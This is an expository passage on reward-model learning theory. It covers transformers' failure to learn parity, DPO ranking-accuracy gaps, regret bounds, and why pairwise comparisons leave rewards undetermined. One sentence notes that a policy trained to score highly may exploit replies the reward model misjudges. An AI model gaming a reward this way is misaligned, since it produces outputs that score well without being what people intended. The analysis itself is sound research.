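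However, the argument depends on the subset being random and unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the features. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that their result doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent, which uses only a few examples at a time, cannot learn parity. The gradient on a single example depends on that example's label, and the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from many such gradients. An earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), conjectures that carefully chosen starting weights would let gradient descent learn a random parity in polynomial time, even if the weights were chosen independently of the subset. Ordinary training does not start from such weights.

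### How much of a transformer's weight space computes a function

Reward models built from language models are transformers. At each layer, a transformer uses attention to update its representation of every position in the text, taking weighted averages over other positions. Transformers can represent parity but consistently fail to learn it. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* by asking what share of all possible weight settings computes a given function.

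Kövér and colleagues' main concept is sensitivity. A function's sensitivity on a string of bits is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped. Earlier work mostly used the average over all strings, whereas they use the whole sensitivity profile, which counts how many strings have each level of sensitivity. The table shows the profiles of three functions on the eight three-bit strings.

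| Function | Output is 1 when | Strings with sensitivity 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | the number of 1s is even | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| FIRST | the first bit is 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MAJORITY | there are more 1s than 0s | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |

The contrast grows with string length. At 100 bits, PARITY has a sensitivity of 100 on every string, and FIRST has a sensitivity of 1. MAJORITY has a sensitivity of 0 on about 84% of strings, because flipping one bit changes the output only when the vote is nearly tied.

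Kövér and colleagues prove that almost every transformer has many strings with sensitivity 0 once its inputs are long enough. The transformer produces its answer at the last position, where attention averages over all $N$ bits, so flipping one bit usually changes the output by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$. They count a function as recognised only if the output is more than a fixed margin above zero for "yes" and more than the same margin below zero for "no", so when $N$ is large, a change this small can't switch the answer.

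Layer normalisation, a step that divides a layer's activations by their spread, offers a way around this. If the spread is close to zero, dividing by it can turn a tiny change into a large one. However, the weight settings that produce such a small spread occupy very little of the weight space. After bounding their volume, Kövér and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has at least

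$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity 0 for every sufficiently large $N$, where $D$ is the network's width and $L$ its number of layers.

PARITY and FIRST have no such strings, so if the network is wide enough for its depth, the weight settings that recognise either function on arbitrarily long inputs form a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume, just as a line has no area, so weights chosen at random have zero probability of landing in it. MAJORITY has exponentially many strings of sensitivity 0, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the set of weight settings that recognise MAJORITY has positive volume, but they haven't proved that having many such strings is enough.

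Average sensitivity would suggest a different order, since it is 1 for FIRST and about 8 for MAJORITY at 100 bits. If every long string receives a random label, the resulting function has at least one string of sensitivity 0 only about 63% of the time, so the result doesn't simply reflect how common such functions are.

The contrast between FIRST and MAJORITY depends on idealising layer normalisation by leaving out the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. This constant also limits how much layer normalisation can amplify a change. Kövér and colleagues show that when the constant is included, no weight setting recognises any of these three functions on arbitrarily long inputs.

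### From random weights to trained ones

Kövér and colleagues also trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. The models learned FIRST and MAJORITY perfectly but failed on PARITY. Randomly initialised models had sensitivities heavily skewed towards 0, and a bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training.

The success on FIRST shows that the theorem may imply little about inputs of ordinary length. For a transformer with a width of 512 and six layers, the formula gives more strings of sensitivity 0 than there are strings in total for inputs of up to 300 bits. The theorem therefore can't apply to that network at 100 bits, so it can't explain a failure on PARITY at that length.

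The theorem also concerns random weights, which training is meant to change. Kövér and colleagues connect it to training through an analogy to Bayesian inference, in which the data reweight an initial random distribution over weights, so a set that starts with probability zero keeps probability zero. Gradient descent, however, can move towards a set of measure zero. In a model with one weight that predicts $y = wx$, the setting $w = 2$ has measure zero, yet gradient descent moves towards it if the data follow $y = 2x$. The theorem makes it plausible that training rarely reaches sensitive functions, but the evidence that it actually fails to reach them comes from experiments.

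In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers to compute the parity of eight bits. Only 256 eight-bit strings exist and the largest training set had 65,536 examples, so the data repeated strings many times. Even so, accuracy on the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs. The models had ample data and didn't have to work out which bits mattered, so training seems to have failed to find weights that compute the function. Altabaa and colleagues favour Hahn and Rofin's (2024) explanation that if a function is very sensitive to its input, small changes in the weights also disrupt it, so the weights that work lie in narrow, isolated regions.

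The same transformers learned MAJORITY, and some models trained on strings of up to 32 bits still worked on 256-bit strings. The transformers could also learn the parity of a few fixed positions from short strings, but at each length from 64 bits up, at most one of 25 runs succeeded.

### Are intended rewards like the hard cases?

Most useful targets are probably easier to learn than parity. Gradient descent works when partial progress towards the target reduces the loss. With parity, there is almost no partial progress to make, because knowing all but one of the relevant bits is no better than guessing. By contrast, a reply with more of the qualities people like is usually somewhat better.

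Researchers have proved that gradient descent can fully recover some structured functions that a network is able to represent. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this for targets in which each output depends on a weighted sum of features, averaged over a fixed group of positions. A one-layer transformer recovers the target's parameters, and after $T$ steps its error above the unavoidable minimum is proportional to $1/T$, so ten times as many steps cut the excess error to a tenth. The proof assumes simplified attention, normally distributed inputs and effectively unlimited data. These conditions are very different from those of a language model judging an essay.

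More detailed labels can also help. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. Training on the parity alone was much slower than also training on the slope in each image, and the gap grew rapidly with the number of images. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers to determine whether a graph contained a particular edge. The transformers failed with only the final answer as a label but could learn the task with labels for every edge. A single preference between two long replies is more like a final-answer label than a set of detailed labels.

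But some intended rewards change abruptly. Suppose a user asks for a program, and the intended reward is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. If a correct program has 200 characters and there are 100 possible characters, there are 19,800 ways to change one character. If every character matters, each of these changes reduces the reward to 0.

Changing one character can change this reward but rarely does, whereas flipping any bit always changes parity. Almost all strings of 200 characters are far from any working program, so their reward stays at 0 when one character changes. The reward is more like a function that outputs 1 only if every bit is 1, which Altabaa and colleagues found easy for transformers to learn. So a reward that can depend on a single character isn't necessarily hard to find.

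The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because a model that scores every program 0 is almost perfect on random strings but useless as a reward model. Developers need a reward model to distinguish working programs from nearly identical broken ones, where the reward is most sensitive to small changes. Judging a program can also require following what it does. If a program flips a setting many times, whether it works may depend on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which is the parity function.

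Writing out intermediate steps can make such problems much easier. Altabaa and colleagues report that with reasoning enabled, GPT-5 solved most of their tasks, including parity, on inputs of up to 128 items. A reward model that outputs a score directly doesn't write out these steps, but when the task is to judge code, developers can often run the program instead of relying on the model's score.

Reward models also start from trained language models, which already represent a great deal about language and code. The parity theorem assumes a target chosen at random, and Kövér and colleagues' theorem assumes random weights, so neither directly describes this kind of training. Experiments are needed to determine how much starting from a trained model helps with a particular reward.

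### A gap measured in preference learning

An early attempt to measure how far preference training falls short of its own ideal involved direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on comparisons. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

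This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often trained policies gave the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one. They called this ranking accuracy, but a reward model's ranking accuracy is based on scores, not probabilities.

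They also calculated the accuracy that perfect training would achieve. Even perfect training can leave some pairs in the wrong order, because it multiplies the starting odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ by $\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is the proportion of people who prefer $y_w$. Suppose 73% prefer $y_w$, as with replies A and B in the bread example, but the starting policy is 100 times as likely to produce $y_l$ as $y_w$. With $\beta = 0.1$, perfect training multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so $y_w$ ends up 220 times as likely as $y_l$. With $\beta = 1$, it multiplies them by only 2.7, so $y_l$ remains 37 times as likely as $y_w$.

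Chen and colleagues tested four open models with 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr. On one set of comparisons, the models' ranking accuracy was 40% to 42%, while the median ideal accuracy over a range of $\beta$ was 93% to 99%. After adjusting for reply length, the figures were 53% or 54% for the models and 73% to 98% for the ideal medians. The gaps between actual and ideal accuracy ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

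Chen and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the DPO loss, which depends on how far the policy has improved on its starting point rather than on whether it now ranks the two replies correctly. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$ and starting odds of 100 to 1 against $y_w$, the loss begins at 0.69 and must fall to 0.49 before the ranking reverses. The probabilities of long replies can differ by far more. If the starting odds are $e^{50}$ to 1, the loss must fall below 0.007. Training can reduce the average loss more easily by widening the gap within pairs already ranked correctly, and they found that DPO rarely corrected a wrong ranking.

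These results show that a trained policy can fall well short of its objective's optimum, but they don't show that reward models rank replies badly. Low ranking accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean poor replies. Chen and colleagues found that while the policy was close to its starting point, ranking accuracy rose together with the rate at which judges preferred the model's replies. Once the policy had moved far away, the two moved in opposite directions.

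*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that the two methods' objectives differ when the best policy under RLHF still favours the rejected reply, as in the example with $\beta = 1$. In that case, DPO still pushes the policy towards the preferred reply. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) evaluates DPO by the sign of the difference inside its loss, which measures improvement over the starting policy. The paper separates the limits on what the policy can represent from the properties of the loss.

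*AMaPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, still uses Chen and colleagues' measure to track training. *The Value Axis* (2026) instead measured the choices that models make. It used DPO to train 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, each to prefer one item, such as a bolt cutter. Given four or five options, with alternatives they hadn't seen in training, the models picked the preferred item 88% of the time, up from 27% before training. This shows that DPO can reliably change a model's choices when the preference is simple. A fixed liking for one object is much simpler than a preference between two long replies, though, so the result doesn't show that the 2024 gap has closed.

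## The guarantees proved for deep reward models

Gradient descent can fail to find functions that a network can represent, such as parity, but several papers prove that fitting comparisons recovers the intended reward under certain assumptions. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves the result closest to practice. It measures success by regret, which is how far the intended reward of the reply with the highest learned score falls short of the best reply's, averaged over all prompts. In the bread example, regret is 1 for a reward model that puts B first and 0 for any model that puts A first.

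The proof first bounds the network's error in predicting new comparisons, then the gap between its scores and the intended rewards, and finally the regret.

### Two sources of error

Let $L(r)$ be the average loss of a reward function $r$ on new comparisons, and $\hat L(r)$ its average loss on the $N$ comparisons in the dataset. The excess risk of the trained network $\hat r$ is $L(\hat r) - L(r^*)$. For example, a network that scores A and B equally has an excess risk of $0.69 - 0.58 = 0.11$ on votes between them. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions that networks of the chosen size can compute, then

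$$L(\hat r) - L(r^*) \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_{r \in \mathcal{F}} L(r) - L(r^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{2 \max_{r \in \mathcal{F}} \big|L(r) - \hat L(r)\big|}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

To see why, let $\tilde r$ be the network in $\mathcal{F}$ that predicts new comparisons best. Its loss exceeds that of $r^*$ by the approximation error. Training is assumed to find the best fit, so the trained network fits the dataset at least as well as $\tilde r$. It can do worse on new comparisons only if, for one or both networks, the loss on the dataset differs from the loss on new comparisons. The sampling error accounts for this difference, and the factor of 2 appears because the difference can arise for both networks.

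Universal approximation concerns only the first term, the approximation error, which a large enough network can make as small as one likes. But enlarging the network also increases the sampling error, because a more flexible network can fit more of the chance patterns in the data.

Luo and colleagues quantify this trade-off. Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $k$ the smoothness of the intended reward, where $k = 2$ means roughly that its slopes and curvatures are bounded. They fix the network's width and let its depth grow with a parameter $M$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the approximation error is $M^{-2k/d}$ and the sampling error is $M/\sqrt{N}$. The table shows both errors for 10 inputs, a smoothness of 2 and a million comparisons.

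| $M$ | Approximation error | Sampling error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 139 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Setting the two errors equal gives a bound on the excess risk of $N^{-k/(d+2k)}$, which is $N^{-1/7}$ here.

Luo and colleagues saw the same trade-off in simulations with a known reward, 10 inputs and 16,384 training comparisons. As they made the networks wider and deeper, regret first fell and then rose, though a broad range of sizes did almost equally well.

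### From predictions to choices

A reward model can predict preferences well and still give inaccurate scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising the reward gap between two replies from 5 to 6 raises the chance of preferring the better one only from 99.3% to 99.8%, so votes reveal little about the size of large gaps. The bound therefore gets worse as the range of rewards grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with the largest reward.

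Accurate scores also require enough comparisons linking the replies. Suppose four replies receive 100,001 votes: 50,000 between A and B, 50,000 between B and C, and one between C and D. A model can predict such votes very well and still be badly wrong about D's score. The bound on the squared error of the scores includes a factor that grows as these links weaken. It is 1.5 when all six pairs get equal numbers of votes, and about 75,000 in this example.

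The last step bounds regret using the error in the scores. Let $e$ be the average squared error, and suppose for simplicity that each prompt has two replies. On prompts where the two intended rewards differ by at most some threshold $\eta$, a wrong choice loses at most $\eta$ in reward. On the other prompts, a wrong choice requires the errors in the two scores to total more than $\eta$, which can happen on at most about a fraction $e/\eta^2$ of prompts. Leaving out constants, regret is at most $\eta + e/\eta^2$, and setting $\eta = e^{1/3}$ gives a bound of $e^{1/3}$.

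This calculation allows every prompt to be a close call. Luo and colleagues' margin condition limits how many are. It requires that the best reply's chance of beating any given rival be within $t$ of one half on at most a fraction

$$c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

of prompts, where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how clear people's preferences are. Take $c = 1$ and $t = 0.1$, so that a close call is one where at most 60% of people prefer the best reply. With $\alpha = 0.5$, at most 10% of prompts can be close calls. With $\alpha = 0.8$, at most 0.01% can be. Since fewer prompts now contribute to the first term, the bound on regret improves from $e^{1/3}$ to $e^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$.

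### How many comparisons it takes to halve the bound

Putting the steps together, Luo and colleagues prove that with high probability, and up to constants and logarithms, regret is at most

$$N^{-\frac{k}{(d+2k)(3-2\alpha)}}$$

With 10 inputs and a smoothness of 2, the exponent is $-1/21$ without the margin condition, so halving the bound takes about 2.1 million ($2^{21}$) times as many comparisons. A developer who started with 100,000 would need about 210 billion. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the factor is $2^{14} = 16{,}384$, and it approaches $2^7 = 128$ as preferences become clear-cut.

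These figures describe an upper bound, and actual regret may fall much faster. Part of the $2^{21}$ comes from the method of proof. When a reward model picks the wrong reply, the loss is at most the sum of the errors in its scores for the best reply and the chosen reply. Average regret is therefore at most $\sqrt{2e}$. This bound is tighter than $e^{1/3}$ when $e$ is small, and it reduces $2^{21}$ to $2^{14}$ without a margin condition.

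The bound on $e$ may be loose too. In *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026) study a related model in which each competitor has a fixed strength plus a network's adjustment for circumstances, such as a tennis player's age. They prove a bound on the squared error with an exponent twice as large, and show that no method can do better in general. If the same rate holds for reward models, the original factors of $2^{21}$ and $2^7$ fall to about 1,450 and 11.

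The number of inputs matters even more. Liu, Shi and Sun list language models that produce from 768 features (the smallest GPT-2) to 12,288 (GPT-3). With 768 inputs and a smoothness of 2, halving the original bound would take $2^{1,158}$ times as many comparisons. Developers train useful reward models on far less data, so real rewards must have structure that this calculation ignores. The features may, for instance, vary in only a few independent ways. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, remark that the features of meaningful prompts and replies usually lie on a low-dimensional surface. If the effective number of inputs is 10, the earlier figures may be closer to the truth, but nobody has measured that number for the intended reward.

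### Does practice meet the assumptions?

The guarantees assume that a smooth true reward exists, which is uncertain. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N* points out that if people only compare replies, it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists beyond the order of the replies. Smoothness also depends on the language model's features. When one word such as "not" reverses a reply's value, the reward is smooth only if the model gives the two versions clearly different features. Luo and colleagues also assume a fixed, finite list of replies, each with its own smooth function of the prompt. Their bound worsens as the list grows, and a list of all possible texts would be far too long for the bound to be useful.

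**The comparison model is correct.** Luo and colleagues allow many models besides Bradley-Terry, including ones with ties, but the developer has to use the right one. Suppose annotators' noise follows a normal distribution. In the bread example, Bradley-Terry would then infer a gap of 1.67 between A and B and the same gap between B and C, but a gap of 3.76 between A and C instead of their sum, 3.34. No set of scores fits all three gaps, although the best fit still puts A first. Bradley-Terry is probably a tolerable approximation for choosing the best reply, but a worse one for measuring gaps.

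The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible fit, which doesn't happen in practice, and Luo and colleagues don't study optimisation. If training stops short of the best fit, the shortfall in training loss adds directly to the bound on the excess risk. Developers usually stop after one pass through the data on purpose. Their networks are also large enough to fit almost any labels, so the sampling term in the bound no longer gives a useful limit. The theorem instead ties the network's size to the amount of data, but the resulting sizes are impractical. For 10 inputs and a million comparisons, the formulas give a network about a million units wide and nearly 300,000 layers deep. The theorem is useful for showing how fast error falls with more data, but its constants are far too large to predict the error of any real reward model.

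**The data cover the relevant replies.** This fails for text if taken literally. When each reply appears in only one comparison, nothing links most replies, and the factor that was 75,000 above becomes infinite. A reward model can only work by treating replies with similar features as similar, so the data need to cover the features. Coverage of good replies is a problem for any method. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes earlier worst-case results in which the best reply is so rare under the starting policy that a learner is unlikely ever to sample it. If its probability is one in a million, the learner needs roughly a million samples to find it.

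The improved rate also needs the margin condition, which is hard to satisfy when the replies being compared are similar. Sun and colleagues consider replies whose intended rewards are normally distributed. Annotators who choose according to Bradley-Terry pick the better of two random replies about 67% of the time when the variance is 1, and about 84% of the time when it is 10. Luo and colleagues suggest filtering out ambiguous comparisons, and in their simulations regret rose as they made more labels ambiguous. But filtering cannot make preferences clearer on the prompts that users later send.

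### Networks over embeddings and linear rewards

Sun and colleagues' theorem fits language models better in two respects. First, the network takes the features of a reply as input, so it can apply what it learns from one reply to another even if no comparisons link them. Second, the theorem does not assume that training reaches the global minimum, which Sun and colleagues call unrealistic. Training only has to come close, but the allowed gap shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

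They prove that, under these conditions, the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones and, on a large part of the feature space, the gaps between learned rewards converge to the intended gaps. The theorem doesn't cover the gaps elsewhere. It also shows that clear preferences make it easier to choose the best reply but harder to learn how much better it is, which matters in penalised reinforcement learning. If two replies have equal rewards, an error of 0.001 in the predicted probability corresponds to an error of about 0.004 in the gap. If the true gap is 5, the same error in the probability corresponds to one of about 0.15 in the gap.

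The fastest rate belongs to a much less expressive model. Zhu and colleagues assume that the intended reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r^*(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y)$, and estimate the weights by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. With high probability, the typical error in the estimated gaps, averaged over the pairs in the dataset, is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

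where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving this error takes four times as many comparisons, whether there are 10 features or 8,192. More features raise the number of comparisons needed only in proportion. The best fit is also easy to compute, because the loss has no local minima to get stuck in.

This result's fast rate depends on assuming that the approximation error is zero. A weighted sum cannot represent the earlier rule about casual tone and jokes, so more comparisons cannot help it learn that rule. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds the same kind of persistent error in learning from numerical ratings. Fitting the ratings directly leaves a term in the error bound for the mismatch between the model and the true reward, and more data doesn't remove it. Fitting differences between ratings removes the term if the mismatch is only a constant for each prompt.

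*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) describes the linear assumption as "widely used". The assumption is more plausible when the features come from a capable language model, since the last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of those features. But Zhu and colleagues hold the features fixed, while developers usually train the earlier layers too, which changes the features.

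Even when the linear assumption is true, estimating reward gaps accurately on the dataset doesn't guarantee good choices. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four replies in which always choosing the highest-scoring one has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however large the dataset. This happens because some replies are compared too rarely. A method that lowers the scores of those replies succeeds on the same data.

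### Learning more values

None of these theorems establishes how much data is needed to learn a wider range of values. Im and Li (2025) study this question for direct preference optimisation in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*. In their setting, each of $K$ values has its own prompts, such as statements about taking risks, and the model should endorse some statements and reject others. The prompts for each value form two clusters in the model's feature space. Different values lie along perpendicular directions, so learning about one barely affects another.

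Im and Li follow gradient descent for a limited number of steps, so they don't need to assume that it reaches the best fit. They simplify in other ways: only the last layer changes, replies are one token long, and the test prompts come from the same clusters as the training prompts. With $Q$ training examples per cluster, their bound on the proportion of new comparisons that the model gets wrong is

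$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q/45}$$

To keep this below 5%, $Q$ must be about 880 for 10 values, 1,000 for 100 values and 1,110 for 1,000 values. The number of examples per value therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of values, and the total grows slightly faster than the number of values.

The growth rate is more informative than the absolute numbers. Im and Li say that 10 values need more than 875 examples each, but in the simplified version of the theorem in the main text, the guaranteed probability that the error bound holds is above zero only when each cluster has at least about 160,000 examples.

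Their experiments support the prediction that learning is slower when there are more values to learn. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on between 1 and 16 personas, and its preferences for the right answers grew more slowly with more personas. In three models, test error after a fixed amount of training rose almost linearly with the number of personas.

The values in this setting never conflict, because each has its own prompts. A model can learn to endorse both caution with money and openness to new ideas, and the logarithm describes how the requirement grows as more such topics are added. The logarithm doesn't apply when two people want opposite answers to the same prompt, since more examples from each of them would only make the disagreement more certain.

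## What comparisons leave undetermined, however many there are

Several reward functions can fit the data equally well, even if developers have unlimited comparisons, an optimiser that always finds the best fit, and annotators who choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the intended reward $r^*$. This is because comparisons carry information only about differences between rewards. Under the same conditions, data made up of values of $r^*$ itself would determine the learned reward on every reply in the data.

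### One free constant for every prompt

With unlimited votes, developers know the exact probability $p$ that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and can convert it back into a reward gap:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the bread example, the log-odds put A's score 1 above B's, B's 1 above C's, and A's 2 above C's. The third gap is the sum of the other two, so the votes provide only two independent numbers for three unknown scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the votes as well as 7, 6 and 5 do. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, in general, scores that reproduce the log-odds exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, as $1 + 1 - 2$ does here. These scores are unique except that the same constant can be added to all of them.

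Annotators normally compare replies to the same prompt, so each prompt's rewards have their own undetermined constant, and a dataset with 50,000 prompts has at least 50,000 of these constants. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons can determine only the weights that affect reward differences. A feature of the prompt alone, such as whether it asks about health, adds the same amount to both replies' rewards and cancels in the difference.

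Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, considers a choice between keeping and replacing an engine. The true reward for keeping it is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and the true reward for replacing it is −0.5 at either. Rawat calculates the reward implied by an ideal DPO policy, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Keeping still beats replacing by 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage, so the implied reward favors the right choice at both. But the implied reward for keeping the engine is 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, which reverses the true order.

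### When the constant matters

The constant cancels when a system chooses among replies to one prompt, and when developers compare two systems' average scores on the same prompts. It doesn't cancel when they compare this month's average with last month's if users have moved from cooking questions to legal ones. The average could then rise or fall because of the constants alone.

Thresholds have the same problem. If an application shows only replies that score above 3, it will show the wrong answer about bread when the reward model's scores are 7, 6 and 5, and block even the best answer when they are 2, 1 and 0. For uses such as safety filters, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends an extra calibration step that converts scores into probabilities. That step needs information that comparisons don't contain, such as labels for whether individual replies are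 acceptable.

The constants can also make a common safeguard fail, which is to train several reward models and use the lowest score any of them gives. Suppose one model correctly scores A, B and C 2, 1 and 0, and another mistakenly scores them 5, 6 and 7. The lowest scores are 2, 1 and 0, so the system picks A. Adding 10 to all the first model's scores doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons, but the lowest scores become 5, 6 and 7, and the system picks C.

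*Helping or Herding?* (2023) deals with this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. On the bread question, the scores 2, 1, 0 and 7, 6, 5 would both become roughly 1, 0, −1. The penalty puts different models on a common level, but that level is only a convention. A prompt with three excellent replies and one with three terrible replies would both have an average score near zero.

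### The noise model turns votes into gaps

Inverting the Bradley-Terry model gives the formula for recovering reward gaps from votes. If annotators never made mistakes, A would beat B in every vote whether the intended rewards were 2, 1 and 0 or 100, 1 and 0, so we could recover only the order from the votes. Noisy comparisons can therefore be more informative than perfect ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two replies are in reward. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having many votes for each pair.

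The noise model can be wrong even when the votes are consistent with it. Suppose annotators' judgements are ten times as noisy for medical answers as for recipes. A gap of 10 between two medical answers then produces the same 73% vote as a gap of 1 between two recipes. The log-odds still sum to zero around every cycle, and Bradley-Terry assigns both pairs a gap of 1. As *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out, a habitual liking for concise answers can also produce log-odds that sum to zero, so this consistency doesn't show that the scores measure considered preferences.

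Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that vote shares can misstate how much a difference matters, even when annotators judge well. A reply that corrects an obvious spelling mistake and one that corrects dangerous medical advice might both win nearly 100% of votes over the uncorrected versions, because the vote share measures how easily people can tell which reply is better.

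If a policy could choose the best reply to each prompt separately, knowing the order of the replies would be enough, as Sun and colleagues argue for reward models in general. But the same weights produce the replies to all prompts, so improving some replies can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during DPO training and found that the loss rose on 27% of them while the average loss fell. Deciding whether such a trade is worthwhile requires knowing how much better one reply is than another.

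*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example that shows how much can depend on this. In it, a model cannot tell three prompts apart, so it must use the same strategy on all of them. The table gives two possible sets of intended rewards, with illustrative numbers.

| Strategy | Rewards on the three prompts, case 1 | Total | Rewards on the three prompts, case 2 | Total |
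|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| B | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 |

On each prompt, the three strategies rank in the same order in case 1 as in case 2, so noiseless comparisons come out the same. But C is the best strategy overall in case 1 and the worst in case 2. In this setting, standard RLHF amounts to giving a strategy one point for each other strategy it beats on each prompt. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so RLHF picks A in both cases.

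Zhao and colleagues prove a general version for a model that has many strategies and cannot distinguish every prompt. For any training algorithm that uses only noiseless comparisons, there is some intended reward on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and the shortfall may be smaller for real rewards.

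The impossibility reportedly remains under Bradley-Terry noise with linear scores. This presumably means that people choose a reply of value $u_1$ over one of value $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. Multiplying every value for one prompt by 10 then leaves these probabilities unchanged, so we can't infer from the votes how much that prompt matters.

### Replies that no comparison links

Even for a single prompt, the constant is harmless only if comparisons link all the replies, directly or through other replies. Suppose annotators compare two short answers, A and B, and two long ones, D and E, but never a short answer with a long one. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer D to E, scores of 2 and 1 for A and B fit the votes equally well whether D and E score 1 and 0 or 11 and 10. A is the best reply in the first case and D in the second. More votes within each pair wouldn't show whether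 A or D is better, but enough votes between A and D would.

A reply that appears in no comparison can have any score. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so unlimited samples would eventually include almost every text. But a reply with a probability of $10^{-30}$ will not appear in any dataset that people could label, so the assumption of unlimited data is especially unrealistic for such replies. Most real datasets use each reply in only one comparison, so how most replies score relative to each other depends on the network's inductive bias. Training a policy to score highly may then lead it to produce replies that this bias causes the network to misjudge.

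### Rewards spread over several steps

When an AI system acts over many steps, people may compare whole attempts at a task while the reward function scores each step. Reinforcement learning describes an attempt as a series of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ joined by actions. The attempt's return is the sum of its step rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

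Suppose a coding agent can submit a program immediately or write tests first, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The table gives two reward functions.

| | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Submit immediately | 6 | 6 |
| Write tests | 0 | 9 |
| Submit after writing tests | 10 | 0 |
| Return from submitting immediately | 6 | 6 |
| Return from testing first | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |

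The original reward is given for submitting a tested program, while the reshaped reward is given for writing the tests, with nothing added for submitting the program afterwards. Each complete attempt gets the same return under both, so comparing complete attempts can't tell them apart.

This is an example of potential shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with $\Phi = 0$ at the end of the task, and replace the reward for each step with

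$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is 10 once the tests are written and 0 in every other state. Over an attempt of $n$ steps, the added terms sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The final potential is zero, so every attempt from the same start changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The constant for each prompt is the one-step case, with the prompt as the starting state and the reply as the only action.

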